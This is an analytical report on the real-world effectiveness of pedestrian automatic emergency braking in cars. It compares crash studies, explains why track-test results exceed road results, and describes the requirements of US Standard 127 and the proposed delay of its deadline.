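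The two Swedish results also differ less than they seem. The earlier one is based on only 77 equipped cars that hit pedestrians in the dark, and its interval easily includes a 17% reduction. Better sensors in newer cars may explain the improvement, as Amin and colleagues suggest, but they did not compare older and newer systems, and chance could explain the change just as well.

Headlights may account for some of the benefit at night. Cars with pedestrian AEB often have better headlights or high-beam assist, which help the driver see people. Cicchino adjusted for headlight visibility, but Amin and colleagues did not, and Keall and Newstead do not list headlights among the factors they adjusted for. AEB itself could also help more at night, because drivers miss more pedestrians in the dark, as they do in bad weather, which leaves more collisions for the system to prevent.

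Only Cicchino published a separate estimate for unlit roads. The system did worse there than in daylight, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. This is good evidence that the system worked less well on unlit roads, but with only about 70 crashes there, her data are much weaker evidence that it didn't work at all.

The cars in her study were also from model years 2017 to 2020, before IIHS began rating pedestrian AEB at night. David Aylor, who managed active safety testing at IIHS, said in 2022 that the systems that did best in its night tests were too new to be included. AAA's tests show how much some models have improved since 2019, so the result for unlit roads may not apply to cars on sale today.

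A study would need roughly 300 pedestrian crashes on unlit roads, split evenly between equipped and unequipped cars, to have even a 50% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. PARTS may already have enough crashes. If 11% of its crashes with non-motorists happened on unlit roads, as in Cicchino's sample, it has almost 1,900 such crashes on unlit roads. But it published separate estimates only where its strict test indicated a difference, so it gave no estimate for pedestrian AEB on unlit roads.

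## What crash records show about deaths and serious injuries

Cars with pedestrian AEB seem to have about 10% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian or cyclist is killed or seriously injured. That estimate comes from the largest study so far and is barely statistically significant. Whether the system reduces deaths specifically is still unknown, because most studies include too few deaths to tell.

### The PARTS injury study

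PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses the same data (98 million vehicles and police reports from 16 states) and method (quasi-induced exposure) as the partnership's 9% estimate for collisions, but it gives separate results for three levels of injury on the KABCO scale.

| Worst injury in the crash | Crashes, equipped cars | Crashes, unequipped cars | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
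|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, including possible injuries (K, A, B or C) | 4,173 | 13,047 | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| Moderate or worse (K, A or B) | 3,077 | 9,557 | 7.9% | 2.1% to 13.3% |
| Fatal or serious (K or A) | 1,268 | 4,223 | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

Each row includes all the crashes in the rows below it, so the three results are not independent confirmations that the system works.

All three reductions are statistically significant. PARTS warns in its summary that some results are not, especially for the most severe crashes, but this applies to comparisons between injury levels and between older and newer cars, not to the 10.0% itself. The estimated reduction is larger for serious crashes than for minor ones, and larger for model years 2020 to 2023 than for earlier ones, but neither difference is statistically significant.

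If the system had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as 10% about 2% of the time. The adjustment for other differences between the cars is a bigger concern. With the control crashes from the partnership's earlier report, the unadjusted reduction in fatal or serious crashes would be about 32%, so the adjustments removed more than two-thirds of it. They assume, among other things, that newer cars kept getting safer after 2019 at the same rate as before. The confidence interval does not account for error in this assumption, and a fairly small error could bring the lower end below zero.

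The PARTS study is more convincing than some earlier ones because it adjusted for automatic high beams on unlit roads. Cicchino could not separate their effect from that of pedestrian AEB.

The same study's much larger figures are for collisions between vehicles. PARTS's summary page, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, leads with up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes. It also quotes NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison as saying that driver assistance systems are "saving lives," but the study included too few fatal crashes to estimate any system's effect on deaths.

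### What a 10% reduction could mean for deaths

Most of the crashes in the fatal or serious group were probably not fatal. About 9% of the pedestrians injured or killed in the United States in 2024 died. If the same share of the injury crashes in the PARTS data were fatal, deaths would make up a little over a quarter of the fatal or serious group. A 14% drop in serious injuries, with no drop in deaths, could then account for the whole 10% reduction.

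Pedestrian automatic emergency braking may reduce deaths less than serious injuries. According to IIHS and HLDI, 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened in the dark without street lighting, compared with 17% of crashes that caused serious injuries. If a system prevented 30% of crashes in daylight or under streetlights and none on unlit roads at night, it would prevent 25% of the serious-injury crashes and 19% of the fatal ones.

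The combined figure could also understate the effect on deaths. If braking slows a car enough that the pedestrian survives with serious injuries, the crash moves from K to A, but the count of fatal or serious crashes stays the same.

PARTS found that ordinary AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 49% overall and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55%, but fatal or serious ones by only 42%. The study suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which these systems may not be able to handle. Pedestrian AEB may have the same weakness, although its results do not show this pattern.

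### Cicchino's estimates for fatal and serious crashes

Cicchino's study of cars with optional pedestrian AEB, which found about a quarter fewer pedestrian collisions, also covered fatal and serious crashes. There were 266 of these, 81 with equipped cars and 185 with unequipped ones. She used the same two measures of exposure as in her main analysis, insured vehicle years and control crashes:

| Fatal and serious crashes included | Measured against insured vehicle years | Measured against control crashes |
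|---|---|---|
| All | 21% fewer (43% fewer to 9% more) | 3% fewer (40% fewer to 56% more) |
| All except those on unlit roads at night | 33% fewer (55% fewer to no change) | 30% fewer (60% fewer to 23% more) |
| Also leaving out speed limits of 50 mph or more and turning cars | 52% fewer (76% fewer to 4% fewer) | 44% fewer (72% fewer to 13% more) |

Neither result for all fatal and serious crashes is statistically significant. Cicchino gives more weight to the 3% figure because that analysis accounts for light, speed limit and turning. She concludes that the system was not meaningfully reducing these crashes. But the analysis included only 130 fatal and serious crashes, because some states' records lacked the needed details. Its confidence interval runs from a large reduction in risk to a large increase, so the result is weak evidence that the system had no effect. Both of her intervals include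 the PARTS estimate of 10%.

The bottom row shows the most encouraging result, but it comes from only about 74 crashes. It also leaves out unlit roads at night and roads with limits of 50 mph or more, where the results were worst, so it probably exaggerates the benefit. In 2019, 48% of US pedestrian deaths occurred in one or both of those conditions.

### Injury severity in the Swedish hospital data

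Pedestrian AEB could reduce serious injuries by preventing collisions or by making the remaining ones less severe. Researchers can examine the second effect directly in Swedish data, because these include hospital diagnoses as well as police reports. Amin and colleagues had hospital records for 713 of the 2,160 pedestrians in their study.

A person counted as seriously injured if their worst injury scored 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. This threshold is written MAIS3+, where MAIS stands for Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale. It is a better measure than a police officer's judgment at the roadside because it relies on doctors' diagnoses.

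| Cars | People with hospital records | MAIS3+ injuries | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped | 138 | 17 | 12.3% | 6.8% to 17.8% |
| Unequipped | 562 | 67 | 11.9% | 9.2% to 14.6% |

The shares are almost identical. The average estimated risks of permanent impairment are also almost identical, at 27.5% for people hit by equipped cars and 27.4% for the others, but these figures come from the same patients and add little independent evidence.

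Amin and colleagues suggest that the system may have either prevented a collision or not braked at all. If so, it prevented a fifth of potential collisions and did nothing in the other four-fifths. If it had often slowed cars before impact, the people they hit should have had milder injuries.

The sample is too small to establish this. With only 17 serious injuries in the equipped group, a pedestrian's risk of serious injury once hit could be anywhere from 37% lower to 70% higher than with an unequipped car. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if equipped cars seriously injured about 4% of the pedestrians they hit, roughly two-thirds less than the share for unequipped cars.

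Comparing only the people who were hit can also be misleading. Pedestrian AEB may be best at preventing slow collisions in good light, which are usually less severe. The remaining collisions would then be more serious on average, which could hide a benefit from partial braking.

For example, suppose 1,000 collisions would have caused 120 serious injuries, or 12%. The system prevents 200 of the milder collisions, which would have caused only 10 of those injuries. If it did nothing else, the remaining 800 collisions would cause 110 serious injuries, or almost 14%. But if it also slowed some of the cars, preventing another 14 serious injuries, the 800 collisions would cause 96, or 12% again. A researcher who compared only these percentages would see no difference, even though braking had made some of the collisions less severe.

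Cicchino offers the same explanation for a similar result. Among 649 pedestrian crashes in her study, the odds of a serious or fatal injury were 9% higher with equipped cars, but the confidence interval was from 41% lower to 100% higher. When she excluded crashes on unlit roads at night, on fast roads or with turning cars, the odds were 40% lower with equipped cars, though that difference could easily be due to chance. She adds that a car braking from a high speed may still hit the pedestrian fast enough to cause a serious injury.

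In the larger PARTS dataset, 30.4% of injury crashes involving equipped cars were fatal or serious, compared with 32.4% of those involving unequipped cars. A gap of that size would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but it could reflect other differences between newer and older cars. After adjustment, the study found reductions of 8.5% in all injury crashes and 10.0% in fatal or serious ones, which imply that the fatal or serious share was only about 2% lower, in relative terms, with equipped cars. So any benefit from partial braking was probably small, or the severity of the remaining crashes largely hid it.

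In AAA's night tests, recent cars often slowed before hitting the dummy, while the 2019 versions never braked. The Swedish cars were from model years 2012 to 2022, so it is more plausible that AEB often did nothing in them than in the newest cars. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rizzi and colleagues that did find milder injuries with AEB, at pedestrian crossings with a low or medium safety standard and at speeds up to 50 km/h (31 mph).

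The system can reduce serious injuries even if the remaining collisions are just as severe. If equipped cars hit 20% fewer people and the same share of those people are seriously hurt, serious injuries also fall by 20%. Combining the Swedish collision and hospital results gives a rough estimate of 17% fewer serious injuries, with an interval from 50% fewer to 38% more.

### Studies of deaths alone

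No published study seems to have compared pedestrian deaths involving equipped and unequipped cars in a way that could show how many deaths the system prevents. Sulle, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Harnessing ADAS for Pedestrian Safety*. They used vehicle identification numbers to find which cars in the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), the federal database of fatal crashes, had driver assistance features. Cars with such features were involved in 21.4% of the pedestrian deaths they analyzed from 2018 to 2022.

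That percentage does not show whether the features save lives, because the study did not measure how much the equipped cars were driven. A 21.4% share of deaths would be lower than expected if those cars did 30% of the driving, but higher than expected if they did 15%. The study also grouped pedestrian AEB with other features, including some that cannot detect a person, such as traction control.

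The study's sample may also not represent pedestrian deaths in general. Sulle and colleagues report that 46% to 51% of the deaths happened in daylight, depending on whether the car had driver assistance. NHTSA's figure for all pedestrian deaths in 2024, from the same database, is 20%. Sulle and colleagues conclude that driver assistance prevents some deaths, but their data cannot support that conclusion.

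PARTS plans to study fatal crashes using FARS. NHTSA lists one PARTS report that uses FARS, but it covers lane keeping. Another PARTS report, MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, examines the conditions in which equipped cars make up an unusually large or small share of crashes, but it does not estimate overall effectiveness. For pedestrian AEB, it identifies crashes involving people aged 15 to 19 as a subject for further research.

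### How many crashes a study needs

A study needs many crashes to detect a small effect. If the equipped and unequipped groups are about the same size and there are plenty of control crashes, the number of relevant crashes needed in each group is approximately:

crashes per group = 2 × (1.96 ÷ ln(1 − reduction))²

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. For a 10% reduction, ln(0.9) is about −0.105, and the formula gives about 700 crashes. With that many, an estimated reduction of 10% would be just large enough to be statistically significant. But estimates vary by chance, so a study of this size would miss a true 10% reduction about half the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 gives the number of crashes needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

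| True reduction | Crashes per group for a 50% chance | Crashes per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,900 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 700 | 1,400 |
| 20% | 150 | 320 |
| 30% | 60 | 120 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many crashes, and studies that adjust for other factors need even more. Based on crash counts alone, the PARTS interval for fatal or serious crashes would be about 4% to 15%, but the published interval is 1.5% to 17.8%. The published interval is as wide as if the study had only half as many crashes, so a more realistic requirement for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction may be 2,800 crashes per group.

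Cicchino's study included 266 fatal and serious crashes, too few to give it more than about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a 10% reduction. The lack of a significant result therefore does little to show whether the system has an effect of that size.

If 9% of the injury crashes in the PARTS data were fatal, the data probably include about 360 fatal crashes with equipped cars and 1,190 with unequipped ones. With those numbers and similar adjustments, an estimated 10% reduction in deaths would have an interval from about 24% fewer deaths to 7% more.

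Enough pedestrians die nationwide for a good study. In 2024, at least 4,531 pedestrians died after being hit by the front of a car, SUV, pickup or van. If a fifth of those vehicles had pedestrian AEB, equipped vehicles would be involved in about 900 deaths a year, or 2,800 in just over three years.

A suitable measure of exposure is harder to find. FARS contains only fatal crashes, so it lacks the ordinary rear-end collisions that researchers use as control crashes. Cars struck from behind in fatal crashes would probably be a poor substitute, because those crashes are rarer and may happen on different roads and at different times from fatal pedestrian crashes. PARTS cites research suggesting that the assumptions behind quasi-induced exposure may not hold for fatal crashes, and it plans to use a different measure.

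### Why national totals cannot settle the question

Researchers could also check whether pedestrian deaths fall as the system spreads, but this is difficult mainly because most cars on the road still lack it. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) estimates that 21% of US registered vehicles had pedestrian AEB in 2023, and that another 5% had been offered with it as an option the buyer didn't choose.

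That is far below the share among new cars, which MITRE put at more than 90% for model year 2023, because Americans keep their cars for a long time. The average passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the nonprofit National Safety Council. HLDI predicts that pedestrian AEB will not reach 95% of registered vehicles until 2046.

The expected effect on the national total is:

fall in deaths = share of vehicles equipped × reduction per equipped vehicle × share of deaths the system could affect

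The system could affect about 64% of pedestrian deaths. If each equipped vehicle causes 10% fewer of these deaths, then with 21% of vehicles equipped, total pedestrian deaths would be 0.21 × 0.10 × 0.64 = 1.3% lower than without the system. That is about 100 of the 7,367 deaths in 2023. Using the two ends of the PARTS interval instead of 10% gives a range of about 15 to 175 deaths. If the system could affect every pedestrian death, the estimate with the 10% reduction would be about 155.

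These figures are approximate. Newer cars tend to be driven more than older ones, so equipped vehicles probably account for more than 21% of driving. The 10% estimate covers fatal and serious crashes together, so the effect on deaths alone may be smaller or larger.

The change from one year to the next would be smaller still. HLDI expects the share of vehicles with any kind of front AEB to rise from 28% in 2023 to 51% in 2028, or almost 5 percentage points a year. If pedestrian AEB spreads at the same pace, each year it would prevent only about 20 more deaths than the year before. An annual total of about 7,000 deaths can vary by 165 in either direction by chance alone.

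Actual changes have been much larger. Pedestrian deaths rose by 905 from 2020 to 2021 and fell by an estimated 551 from 2024 to 2025. The fall in the first half of 2025 was the largest in 15 years of tracking by the Governors Highway Safety Association. According to Axios, the association mentioned in its report that pedestrian AEB can improve safety but did not directly attribute the fall to any cause.

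Pedestrian AEB cannot have been the main reason. Even if it prevented every death it could affect, adding it to another 5% of vehicles would reduce total deaths by only about 3%, or roughly 225. Newer cars are driven more, which would raise that number, but probably not to 551.

A steady or rising death total would not show that the system had failed, either, because other changes, such as growth in driving, can offset the lives that a safety feature saves. The National Safety Council cites a projection that driver assistance features of all kinds could prevent about 249,000 US traffic deaths from 2021 to 2050, while annual deaths would stay roughly stable.

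The effect should grow as older cars leave the road. With pedestrian AEB on 95% of vehicles, a 10% reduction would prevent about 430 deaths a year at 2024 levels. Even that is less than the estimated fall in pedestrian deaths between 2024 and 2025.

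## Why good track results have not produced equal results on the road

Pedestrian AEB stops for most dummies in daylight track tests, but on public roads equipped cars still hit most of the people they would have hit without it. In the 2017 U.S. Department of Transportation forecast by Yanagisawa and colleagues, the best cars avoided about 78% of the simulated crashes that matched a track test. Cicchino found roughly 26% fewer pedestrian collisions on the road, and most other studies found a smaller effect. The difference of 52 percentage points can be used to judge roughly how much each explanation could matter.

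Part of this gap comes from which crashes are counted. The 78% forecast covered only crashes that matched a test. For all fatal crashes in which a light vehicle first hit a pedestrian, the forecast was 24%. *Holistic pedestrian safety assessment for average males and females* shows how much the mix of crashes matters. Its simulated braking system avoided a crash in 24,081 of 61,914 scenarios, or 39%, but the reduction in crash risk was 81.7% when each scenario was weighted by how likely it was in Europe.

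Forecasts for other kinds of AEB have also been too high. *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*, a review that mostly covers rear-end crashes, reports crash reductions of 27% to 46% in field studies and 40% to 72% in simulations. It attributes the difference to how often drivers use the systems, how they drive and what the roads are like.

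### Speed, darkness and movement in fatal crashes

Fatal pedestrian crashes tend to happen on faster, darker roads than nonfatal ones. The table uses US figures from IIHS and HLDI for 2019, except in the darkness row, which uses figures for 2020.

| Condition | Share of all pedestrian crashes | Share of fatal ones | Euro NCAP and IIHS braking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 40 mph or more | 32% | Over 60% | No test above 37 mph |
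| Dark without street lighting | 14% | 36% | Some scenarios, up to 37 mph |
| Car turning | Over a third | Few | Euro NCAP only, up to 16 mph by day |

High speed and darkness often occur together. In 2019, 18% of US pedestrian deaths happened on unlit roads at night where the limit was at least 50 mph. A system that improved only in the dark or only at high speed would still do little in those crashes. From 2009 to 2016, pedestrian deaths rose 56% in the dark, where these systems work less well, and 20% in daylight, according to an earlier study that Cicchino cites.

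The movements in the tests are more realistic. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that in 92% of fatal frontal crashes where the driver had not tried to avoid the person, the vehicle was going straight and the person was crossing, standing in the road or walking along it. The tests cover all these situations, though not at the speeds that matter most.

When Cicchino left out unlit roads at night, roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, and turning cars, her estimated reduction in collisions rose from about 26% to 47%. These conditions would explain at most about two-fifths of the gap between track and road results, because such a selective comparison probably exaggerates the benefit.

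The Swedish evidence suggests that speed and darkness play a smaller role in the gap between track and road results. Amin and colleagues found only a 20% reduction on roads with limits of 31 mph or less, and the same reduction in daylight. If speed and darkness were the main problem, the system should do nearly as well in slow daytime traffic as on the track.

A newer American study by MITRE also found no clear effect of lighting. It analyzed 7,447 crashes in which the front of a car hit and injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist, and compared the share of cars with pedestrian AEB under different conditions. If the system worked by day and failed in the dark, equipped cars would make up a larger share of the cars in these crashes in the dark than in daylight. MITRE found no significant difference in their share by lighting, weather, road surface, number of lanes or what the person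 was doing before the crash.

This is fairly good evidence against a very large difference between lit and unlit roads. If a quarter of the cars had the system and 11% of the crashes happened on unlit roads, the study would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as Cicchino's, with about a third fewer collisions on lit roads and a third more on unlit ones. But it would usually have missed a smaller difference, such as a 10% reduction on lit roads and none on unlit roads.

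Only the ages of the driver and the person hit made a significant difference. Equipped cars had a higher-than-average share of collisions with people aged 15 to 19 and 65 or older. MITRE had no control group for the ages of the people hit and does not explain the pattern.

### Older cars in the crash studies

Crash studies lag behind the technology because researchers have to wait for enough crashes. The cars in Cicchino's study were from model years 2017 to 2020 and those in the Swedish data were from 2012 to 2022, while AAA's latest tests used 2024 and 2025 models. Some models now avoid most collisions in a night test in which their earlier versions never braked, so the age of the cars could explain much of the difference between current night tests and past crash records.

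Vehicle age is a poor explanation for the daytime gap between track and road results. The cars that Yanagisawa and colleagues tested were older than most of those in Cicchino's study, yet they avoided a walking adult in 80% of daytime runs. The mostly newer cars in Cicchino's study had only 32% fewer pedestrian collisions in daylight.

Road data are mixed on how fast the systems have improved. For braking that responds to other vehicles, PARTS found that the reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. A similar gain for pedestrian AEB would close about a tenth of the gap. In General Motors vehicles, the estimated reduction in pedestrian crashes rose from 14% in an early study to 35% in the recent one. However, the first figure was not statistically significant, and PARTS found no clear improvement across several makes.

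### Clean cars, dry roads and predictable dummies

A test car is in better condition than many cars on the road. AAA required more than 7/32 of an inch of tire tread, correct tire pressures and no warning lights. Its track was flat, dry and free of potholes. Worn tires, slippery roads and dirty sensors would make the system less effective.

Weather seems to explain little of the gap. The Swedish reduction was no smaller in rain, fog or snow than in good visibility, and MITRE found no significant effect of weather or road surface on pedestrian AEB. Cars with ordinary AEB made up more than their usual share of rear-end crashes on ice, snow and mud, but about 98% of the rear-end crashes studied happened on dry or wet roads. No crash study recorded whether the sensors were dirty, so the effect of dirt is unknown.

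The dummy's predictable path probably matters more. AAA's dummy starts 4 meters from the center line of the car's path, reaches walking speed within the first meter and keeps that speed for the other three. AAA repeats a run if, in the last five seconds, the dummy strays more than 10 cm from its path or the car strays more than 30 cm from the center of its lane. The software therefore gets about two seconds of steady movement to track, and it is always right if it makes the simplest prediction, that the person will keep going.

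Small changes to this setup can greatly reduce performance. In tests by Yanagisawa and colleagues, cars that avoided a walking adult in 80% of trials avoided a running one in only 34%. They also did much worse when a child came from behind an obstruction. If half the adults in real crashes were running, the avoidance rate for adults would fall to about 57%. Nobody seems to have measured how many run, so the size of this effect on the road is unknown.

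Amin and colleagues suggest that the systems do worse with real pedestrians partly because carmakers, trying to prevent false activations, may have made them too cautious. Such a system may brake for a dummy walking steadily on an empty track, but on a busy street it may take longer to confirm a pedestrian and then brake too late or not at all. This would fit the Swedish injury data, in which people hit by equipped cars were injured about as severely as those hit by unequipped cars. The explanation is still conjecture, because the researchers did not know what the software had detected.

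### Tuning to the published tests

Test programs publish their speeds, paths and dummy specifications in advance, so a carmaker can adjust its software until the car passes without making it equally good at avoiding pedestrians outside the test. The best evidence of this would be a sharp drop in performance when one detail of a familiar test is changed.

The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue pants, according to Carrier Management (2025). The 2023 Honda CR-V had earned an "advanced" night rating, the second-highest grade, in that test. In the IIHS clothing experiment by Kidd and Spivey, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of all runs. With low beams on an unlit road, it did not slow even when the dummy wore plain black.

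The comparison is inexact because the rating also included runs with high beams and a dummy standing in the lane. The Subaru Forester, which had the top night rating, avoided the dummy in all but one run of the same experiment. So systems with good ratings can differ in how robust they are.

When AAA changed only the pedestrian's clothing, the Honda Accord went from avoiding two of five night collisions to none, although chance could explain that result. AAA recently found a similar weakness with vehicle targets. Four 2026 models prevented collisions in standard intersection scenarios, but three failed when another vehicle turned into their path, according to Automotive Fleet.

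Before it had a night rating, IIHS also ran its daytime pedestrian tests in the dark with eight small SUV models, one of them with two kinds of headlights. IIHS and HLDI report that most slowed less than in daylight, especially with low beams. When IIHS introduced its night rating later in 2022, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top grade.

Carmakers may have designed their systems for the daytime test, which could explain these results, but darkness also makes detection harder for any camera. The 2021 Toyota C-HR slowed substantially in the dark before IIHS had a night rating, so at least one carmaker had gone beyond the published test.

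None of these experiments can show whether a carmaker deliberately tuned its system to a test. A neural network often does worse on images unlike its training data, even without such tuning. The result for a pedestrian is the same either way, but the remedy may differ. More varied tests would discourage deliberate tuning, while fixing poor generalization also requires more varied training data.

The effect on deaths is just as uncertain. Few pedestrians wear reflective strips over black clothes, so that failure would add few deaths to national totals. The larger concern is that software with this weakness may also fail when pedestrians wear coats, carry umbrellas, push shopping carts or take unusual postures that no program tests. Amin and colleagues conclude that current tests do not seem valid for real-life situations and call for more scenarios.

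### Systems that are off, blocked, badly calibrated or overridden

A system cannot help if the driver has switched it off or something has blocked its sensors. It may also work badly after a repair. A camera behind the windshield usually needs recalibration when a shop replaces the glass, and a radar may need it after work on the bumper.

Small errors in a camera's aim can affect when a car brakes. If the camera points one degree to the side, the software places a person 20 meters away about 35 cm from their true position, unless it detects and corrects the error. A pedestrian walks that far in a quarter of a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels 5 meters. The car would respond late to people crossing from one side and early to people crossing from the other, so poor calibration could cause both missed braking and false activations.

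How often this happens is unknown. The crash studies have no information on windshield replacements or sensor repairs, and AAA did not test badly calibrated cars. Still, these failures are unlikely to explain the whole gap between track and road results. If a system that prevented 78% of collisions was not working in one car in ten, the reduction would fall to 70%. For the reduction to fall to 26%, the system would have to be not working in two-thirds of equipped cars, which is hard to believe for fairly new vehicles.

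Driver override is easier to connect to the crash data. Cicchino found no reduction in turning crashes, and including them lowered her overall result by about nine points. She suggests that some systems may not brake during a turn because the software cannot easily judge whether a driver who is steering can still avoid the crash. She did not measure the cause, however, and the car's sensors may instead have had too narrow a view to detect the person during the turn.

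### Drivers already avoid the easy cases

Drivers avoid most conflicts with pedestrians themselves. A system could do very well across all conflicts and still prevent few collisions, because the ones that drivers fail to avoid may also be hard for the car. Here is an invented example:

| Type of conflict | Conflicts | Collisions without AEB | Collisions that AEB prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as an adult in clear view | 900 | 10 | 9 |
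| Hard, such as a person stepping out from behind a van | 100 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 12 |

The system can prevent a collision in 90% of the easy conflicts and 10% of the hard ones. If drivers did nothing, it would prevent a collision in 820 of 1,000 conflicts, or 82%. But when drivers already avoid collisions in nearly all the easy conflicts, the system prevents only 12 of the remaining 40 collisions, or 30%.

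Real driving supports part of this argument. Haus (2021) studied video from ordinary drivers' cars. The pedestrian was usually in view for more than a second, and all but two of the events ended without a collision. The study did not test whether those two collisions would have been harder for AEB to handle than the near misses.

Inattention weakens the argument, because a driver looking at a phone may hit someone in plain sight, and pedestrian AEB should prevent that kind of collision. Investigators had found no sign of braking in about 46% of the crashes that Haus simulated. Some of those drivers probably had no time to react, but others may not have been looking.

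This explanation also cannot account for why that simulation's forecast of 84% to 87% fewer deaths was wrong. The simulation started with real crashes, so it already excluded the easy cases that drivers avoid on their own. The error more likely came from its assumption that the system would detect everyone in clear view, even at night.

### What event recorders and video could show

Police records usually show whether a car hit someone, and researchers can look up whether the car was built with pedestrian AEB. But MITRE could not determine whether the system was on, working or active in any of the crashes it studied. The data therefore can't be used to distinguish between a system that the driver had turned off, one that never detected the person and one that braked too late.

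Comparing crash counts seems to be a sound method, at least for other kinds of AEB, so this lack of detail does not by itself explain the gap between track and road results. NHTSA reports that a study using individual cars' mileage and electronic driving data found a 50% reduction in rear-end crashes, compared with 48% from the usual method.

An event data recorder, the car's equivalent of a flight recorder, can save the speed, pedal positions and braking for a few seconds before a crash. Some newer recorders also save signals from the automatic braking system. With video of the road, investigators could often separate the possible causes:

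| Evidence from the recorder and video | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| System off, or a fault already present | Switched off, blocked or damaged |
| Person in clear view, but no warning or braking | Missed detection, cautious software or poor calibration |
| Braking canceled as the driver steered or accelerated | Override |
| Person visible for only a fraction of a second | A crash too difficult for the system |
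| Full braking, followed by a fast impact | Too much speed for the available distance |

The car's data recorder alone would not be enough, because it does not show whether the pedestrian was visible. The impact of hitting a person may also be too slight for some recorders to save the data.

Research on the recorders is at an early stage. *Evaluation of PAEB Performance of a GM vehicle using EDR* compared data from a GM vehicle's recorder with data from cameras, position sensors and a robotic test platform. The researchers triggered the crash avoidance systems at low speeds, forward and in reverse, to learn what the recorded signals meant. That work could help investigators read the data after real crashes, but it does not measure how often the system fails on public roads.

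In *Optimization of Braking Strategy for Automatic Emergency Braking System in Vehicle-Pedestrian Accidents*, Qian, Yang and colleagues used recorder data from real pedestrian crashes in China to design a better braking strategy, which they simulated in a Euro NCAP scenario. They did not use the data to find out why existing systems had failed. No published study seems to have used recorders to sort a large set of pedestrian crashes by cause.

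Naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary people's driving for months, could test whether drivers leave only the hard cases for the system. They record both near misses and collisions, so researchers could compare the two. But collisions with pedestrians are rare. The cars in Cicchino's study had 34 police-reported pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years. At that rate, a study of 3,000 cars would take almost a century to record 100 such crashes.

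Carmakers could gather such data much faster from internet-connected cars. According to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, future PARTS studies will try to determine whether a system was on and whether it activated in a crash.

### Ranking the explanations

Until such data exist, any ranking is a judgment. This one concerns collisions of all severities and puts the likely larger causes first.

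| Explanation | Evidence | Possible share of the 52-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians who differ from the standard dummy in movement, clothing or visibility, including any tuning to tests | Measured on the track in a few cars; conjecture for the road | Unknown, possibly the largest |
| High speeds, unlit roads and turning cars | Measured on the road, with conflicting results | From very little to about two-fifths |
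| Drivers already avoid the easy cases | Mostly conjecture | Unknown, possibly large |
| Older cars in crash studies | Partly measured | Little by day, probably more at night |
| Systems off, blocked or badly calibrated | Conjecture | About 8 points for every tenth of cars affected |
| Bad weather and slippery roads | Measured on the road | Probably small |

High speed and darkness are probably the main reasons good track results have not led to an equal reduction in pedestrian deaths. Both are much more common in fatal crashes than in nonfatal ones, and even a system that detects the pedestrian may have too little distance left to brake.

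## What the law requires and the dispute over the US deadline

Carmakers can still legally sell new cars in the United States without automatic braking for pedestrians. Starting on September 1, 2029, most carmakers must meet Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires it. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 1, 2031. The proposal is open for comment, and the legal deadline is still 2029.

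### The pedestrian tests in Standard 127

The standard covers cars, SUVs, pickups and vans rated at up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 and amended it that November. The current text is in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It sets six pedestrian tests:

| Test scenario | Car's speed | Light |
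|---|---|---|
| Adult walks from the right; planned impact a quarter of the way across the car's front | 10–60 km/h (6–37 mph) | Day |
| Adult walks from the right; planned impact at the center | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult runs from the left; planned impact at the center | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child walks out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h (6–31 mph) | Day |
| Adult stands in the lane, facing away | 10–55 km/h (6–34 mph) | Day and dark |
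| Adult walks along the lane, away from the car | 10–65 km/h (6–40 mph) | Day and dark |

NHTSA can test at any speed in these ranges. The car must warn the driver and then brake in time to avoid touching the dummy. In the crossing tests, the car can either stop or slow down enough for the dummy to move out of its path. Unlike Euro NCAP, NHTSA gives no partial credit for a slow impact.

For the dark tests, the track can have no more than 0.2 lux of light, about as much as a full moon gives, apart from the car's own lights. Testers run them with low beams and again with high beams, so a system that needs high beams to detect people would fail. The track must be dry, the sensors clean and the air free of rain and fog. None of the tests involve a turning car.

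After the warning, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second. That could help electric cars that slow when the driver lifts off the pedal, as the Tesla did in AAA's tests. But NHTSA can also test with cruise control on, when the driver isn't pressing the pedal.

The standard requires pedestrian braking systems to operate at up to 45 mph, as news reports often say, but NHTSA says it will not use a performance test to check that requirement. The fastest track test is at 40 mph, and the fastest with a crossing pedestrian is at 37 mph. The standard therefore does little to ensure that a car slows enough from 45 mph to save a pedestrian's life.

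### False-activation tests and the ban on off switches

Standard 127 includes two tests for false activation, both in daylight at 80 km/h (50 mph). In one, the car drives toward a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 meters apart. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver.

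Neither test includes a pedestrian, so a car could pass both and still brake hard for people who walk up to the curb and stop. NHTSA acknowledges that the tests are not comprehensive but believes they represent the most common situations.

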